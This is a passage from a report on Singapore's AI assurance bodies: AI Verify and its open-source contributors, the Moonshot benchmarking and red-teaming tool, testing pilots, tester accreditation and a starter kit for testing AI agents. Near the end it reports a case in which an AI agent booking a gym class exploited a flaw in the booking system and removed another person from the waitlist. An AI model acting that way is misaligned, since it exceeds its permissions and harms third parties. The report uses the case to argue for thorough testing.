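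Other bodies have wider representation. The board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together to discuss AI, includes people from Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also has members from the Ford Foundation, Brown University and the University of Pretoria. A former judge chairs IMDA's own advisory council, which includes a fellow of the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

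### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, a newer organisation with no government owner, makes a similar claim to neutrality. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many of the world's main open-source projects, announced it on 17 June 2026. Appia will publish specifications that turn international AI standards into criteria an assessor can check. If a developer shows that its model meets some of these criteria, a company that builds a product on the model can reuse the evidence and assess only its own part.

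Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, called Appia "neutrally governed". Its 13 initial members are all companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens and firms that assess AI for others.

Appia therefore avoids the problem of belonging to a regulator, but it began with no more representation for the public than the AI Verify Foundation has. It also lacks an owner that answers to a parliament. Google and Microsoft belong to both organisations, so they can put more effort into whichever suits them better.

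## Whether a community builds the tools

By early 2024, few people were contributing code to AI Verify. In the launch release that Microsoft carried, IMDA had hoped for the "collective power and contributions of the global open source community". Lim and Chng (2024), in *Verifying AI*, counted 14 active contributors on GitHub, excluding two automated accounts, and found that they changed the code infrequently. The 14 include any IMDA engineers who worked on the code, so the number of outside contributors was probably lower.

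### What the 2024 analysis found

Sun Sun Lim of Singapore Management University and Gerry Chng of the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a largely sympathetic article about AI Verify. Earlier open-source libraries for testing AI mainly suited data scientists, so the people who built a model often had to check it themselves. AI Verify put similar tests into an application that was easy to install and produced reports managers could read, so a bank's risk team could take part. Lim and Chng also liked that companies could run it on their own computers and that outsiders could add tests as plug-ins.

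They found several likely reasons why there were so few contributors, starting with how little the software could test. Version 0.10 had seven testing tools: three for explainability, two for fairness and two for robustness. The tools worked on models from four common programming libraries. One company in the pilot had struggled to test a human resources chatbot.

The Foundation had also published only three case studies, from IBM, Singapore Airlines and X0PA, with few details about how each company had set up the software or what it changed as a result. The Foundation's documentation was aimed at programmers, governance specialists and risk managers together, and didn't make the benefits clear to any of them.

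Lim and Chng hoped that more users would lead to more contributors, who would improve the toolkit and attract more users. They recommended appointing someone to build the community and working with professional bodies to find contributors. The Foundation had a community manager, Harish Pillay, by about the time the article came out.

### Who writes the code

These findings are more than two years old, and AI Verify has changed since. According to Exceeds AI, which publishes automated summaries of programmers' work, version 2 came out in April 2025 and added support for PyTorch, a popular neural network library missing from Lim and Chng's list. The summary covers one engineer, whose account name begins with "imda", from October 2024 to August 2025. It shows that IMDA was still developing the toolkit, but not how many outsiders were contributing.

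According to the AI Verify Foundation's documentation, version 2.0 still accepts only tables and images as data, and users can install third-party plug-ins. The *aiverify-foundation* page on PyPI, a site where programmers download Python software, lists 13 packages published by the Foundation, though outside developers could publish plug-ins under their own names.

The evidence is better for Project Moonshot, which tests applications built on large language models. It runs benchmarks and does red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Each benchmark combines a set of prompts with a way to score the answers. In one, the model continues a toxic phrase, and a second program rates how toxic the result is. A score of 0 to 19 earns an A, and a score of 80 to 100 earns an E. The software can also generate hostile prompts automatically for red teaming.

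Programmers usually propose changes to an open-source project through a "pull request", which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / aiverify-foundation / moonshot issue stats* lists the accounts behind Moonshot's first 250 pull requests, up to November 2024:

| Account | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "imda" in the account name | At least 234 | 94% |
| Automated account | 8 | 3% |
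| All others | At most 8 | 3% |

Account names don't always show who wrote the code. Some IMDA staff may use personal accounts, and one of the "other" accounts belonged to a maintainer. An IMDA engineer may also have submitted code that a partner company wrote. But IMDA's share is so large that its staff almost certainly did most of the programming.

Outsiders were more active in reporting problems and requesting features. Of the 30 reports and requests on the same list, at least seven came from IMDA accounts and up to 23 from other people. These reports are useful because users may notice faults that the engineers missed, but IMDA's staff still had to do most of the repairs.

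By February 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted 35 contributors to Moonshot's code, who had made 1,159 changes. This count and the earlier list of 17 accounts measure different things, and one programmer can appear under several names, so the figures don't show that participation had doubled. The software was still in beta, available for use but unfinished.

IMDA has also put out a general release of Moonshot, *moonshot-cicd*, that can test an application automatically each time its developers update it. According to its notes, the software was "developed and launched by" IMDA, and anyone who wants to contribute should email the support team. Moonshot's test materials are more open to contributors, since anyone can copy the files, add a test and submit a pull request.

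Outsiders' work is much easier to find in those test materials. AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-data* includes Google's BigBench, a cybersecurity benchmark from the PurpleLlama project, and tests of Tamil and medical knowledge. But IMDA could use a published benchmark without its creators joining the Foundation. Here Moonshot benefits more from open-source work in general than from a community of its own.

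### Contributions other than code

A community can do more than write software. The AI Verify Foundation calls itself a "global open-source community" of AI owners, solution providers, users and policymakers, many of whom would never write code. In December 2023 slides published by JTC 1 (2023), an international standards committee, IMDA said collaboration would bring in different expertise "to collectively experiment, build and improve". By this measure, a hospital that lets others test its chatbot is contributing.

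The Foundation had about 60 members at its launch and more than 90 by November 2023. In May 2024, TechNode Global reported that membership had doubled to over 120. The Foundation's FAQs link to a list of members but don't give a total. Organisations are still joining, and recent members include Resorts World Sentosa and SmartOSC, a technology company that hopes to contribute "real-world insights" from its work with clients.

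However, the number of members is a poor measure of how much work they do. Six months after the Foundation announced it had over 120 members, accounts without IMDA's name had proposed at most eight changes to Moonshot's code. Members' work on particular projects is a more useful measure of the wider community.

The first was the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, which IMDA and the Foundation launched in October 2023 to work out how to test generative AI. IMDA wanted each trial to include the model's developer, a company that used the model in a product, and an outside tester, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches generative AI evaluation sandbox*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the model developers. Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA launches experimental AI platform to reveal cultural gaps in current landscape* names DataRobot and the bank OCBC among the companies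 with applications to test. The testers included EY, TÜV SÜD and Chng's employer, Deloitte, according to CDOTrends' *IMDA, AI Verify Foundation Launch Gen AI Evaluation Sandbox*.

The sandbox was meant to give these companies a "common language" for testing and to produce new benchmarks, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. IMDA and the Foundation started it with a draft catalogue of methods for evaluating language models. Most of the companies' names come from launch announcements, which list who agreed to take part but not what each one produced.

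Moonshot followed in May 2024. The Foundation credits seven "design partners and contributors":

- Thomson Medical, a healthcare company
- Singtel and DataRobot
- GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Damo Academy, two Chinese research organisations
- MLCommons, the Foundation's partner on the AILuminate benchmark

TechNode Global also names IBM and Temasek as partners, and says the partners helped ensure that the tool met industry's needs. That suggests most of them gave advice or tried early versions. MLCommons contributed more concretely, as Moonshot now includes a sample of its AILuminate prompts. The software company H2O.ai said in *H2O.ai collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation* that it had agreed to contribute benchmarks and code, though account names alone can't show whether it did.

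The Veritas integration of April 2025 added a substantial amount of outside code to AI Verify, though the code came from MAS, another public body. The integration gave financial companies a single collection of tools for testing fairness, explainability and robustness in traditional machine learning. MAS and Resaro hosted the launch event with the Foundation, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas AIVerify and Beyond*.

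### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The Foundation's members and partners contributed most clearly in the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot. TechNode Global reported that IMDA and the Foundation paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that were already using generative AI. The organisations came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare. Testing ran from March to May. AI Verify Foundation's *News* reports that more than 100 people from over 30 organisations took part.

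Each tester could work on an application in real use, which is difficult for a volunteer writing code from outside. The pilot's main finding was that risks depend on context, which also makes a shared library of tests less useful. A general benchmark might show that a hospital's chatbot rarely invents facts, but miss that it confuses two drugs with similar names.

IMDA turned lessons from the pilot into a draft Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models. The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and prompts designed to make a system misbehave. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy trustworthiness* reported that the public had four weeks to comment, until 25 June 2025. IMDA released the kit in January 2026. The Foundation's FAQs now list a fifth risk, bias in decision-making, but don't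 indicate whether it came from the consultation.

Moonshot runs the kit's core benchmarks. The kit also recommends examining individual failures and reporting a range of uncertainty with each result. For example, if a chatbot fails 5 of 100 test questions, its true failure rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so reporting only "5%" would make the result look more precise than it is.

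### A market for testing

The Foundation then began helping to build a market for AI assurance. Singapore still has no general AI law. In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim How Khang describes an approach that combines existing laws and targeted interventions with measurable assurance. Companies therefore need firms that can do the testing.

In July 2025 the Foundation and IMDA announced the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues the pilot's work. The organisers charge nothing for introductions or guidance, but testers may charge for their work, especially if they have already done one test for free. The organisers have been working towards paying part of a company's testing fees, and one condition is that the testing takes place in Singapore. They do not expect participating regulators to promise that a tested application will meet their requirements.

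Participants don't have to use the Foundation's software either. If they choose another tool for a test that the Foundation's tools support, IMDA and the Foundation ask them to explain why. Their answers can help improve the software. The arrangement also shows that the Foundation's assurance work no longer depends on companies adopting its tools.

The AI Tester Accreditation Programme followed in May 2026. Teo said companies naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?", The Edge Singapore reported. The Foundation assesses a firm's technical competence, readiness to do the work, finances and standing, and charges no fee. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and firms must reapply to keep it.

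*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Resaro also has a seat on the Governing Committee. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the Foundation recognises each firm for particular skills, so accreditation does not mean a firm can test every kind of AI.

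The Foundation assesses only the technical testing it has agreed on with the firm, so accreditation doesn't cover later changes. Accreditation also excludes risks that arise when a system is used in different ways, changes its behaviour over time or connects to other companies' systems.

### The starter kit for AI agents

Those last exclusions matter for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision and often work through other companies' systems. On 14 October 2026, the day he named the accredited firms, Ng announced a Starter Kit for testing agents. It is mainly a guide, although The Straits Times called it a toolkit. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the agent's activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

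The guide tells testers to examine everything an agent did, as well as the final result. Ng gave the example of an agent that, while booking a gym class in Australia, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the customer got a place could have missed this. A tester following the guide would also check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

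IMDA and the Foundation consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that use or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also took part. The guide includes real cases, and its publishers plan to update it with feedback and new practices.

### Contributors and consultees

This work meets one of IMDA's 2023 aims, which was to bring in expertise because AI testing was immature. The pilot drew on people with direct experience of testing AI products, and IMDA published a guide that any company can use. The participants' experience may also influence testing abroad. Enterprise Singapore, the government's enterprise agency, says in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* that Singapore's proposed international standard for testing generative AI builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit.

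But Ong described a different model when she compared AI testing with cybersecurity, one in which a user who finds a gap writes a test and shares it with everyone. Now a company is more likely to hire a firm to write the test, or to tell IMDA about the gap and let officials decide whether to mention it in a guide. If IMDA leaves out the company's advice, the company has no equivalent to forking the project, as a programmer can when maintainers reject a contribution.

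Unlike volunteer work, paid testing gives firms a reason to do difficult, specialised work, and it brings in someone other than the developer to examine the system. But the tests may stay private. A firm that writes 500 questions to test a hospital's chatbot may want to keep them to sell to the next hospital. The Starter Kit can include the general lesson, but another hospital would still have to write or buy its own questions.

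On the whole, expert firms and official guidance have done more to replace the community-built toolkit envisioned in 2023 than to bring it about. IMDA still publishes its code and invites contributions, but its own engineers appear to do most of the programming, while outsiders mainly supply test data, advice and systems to test. If IMDA and the Foundation subsidise testing, they could ask the firms involved to publish any reusable tests, without confidential data, which would give paid testers a reason to add to the shared tools.
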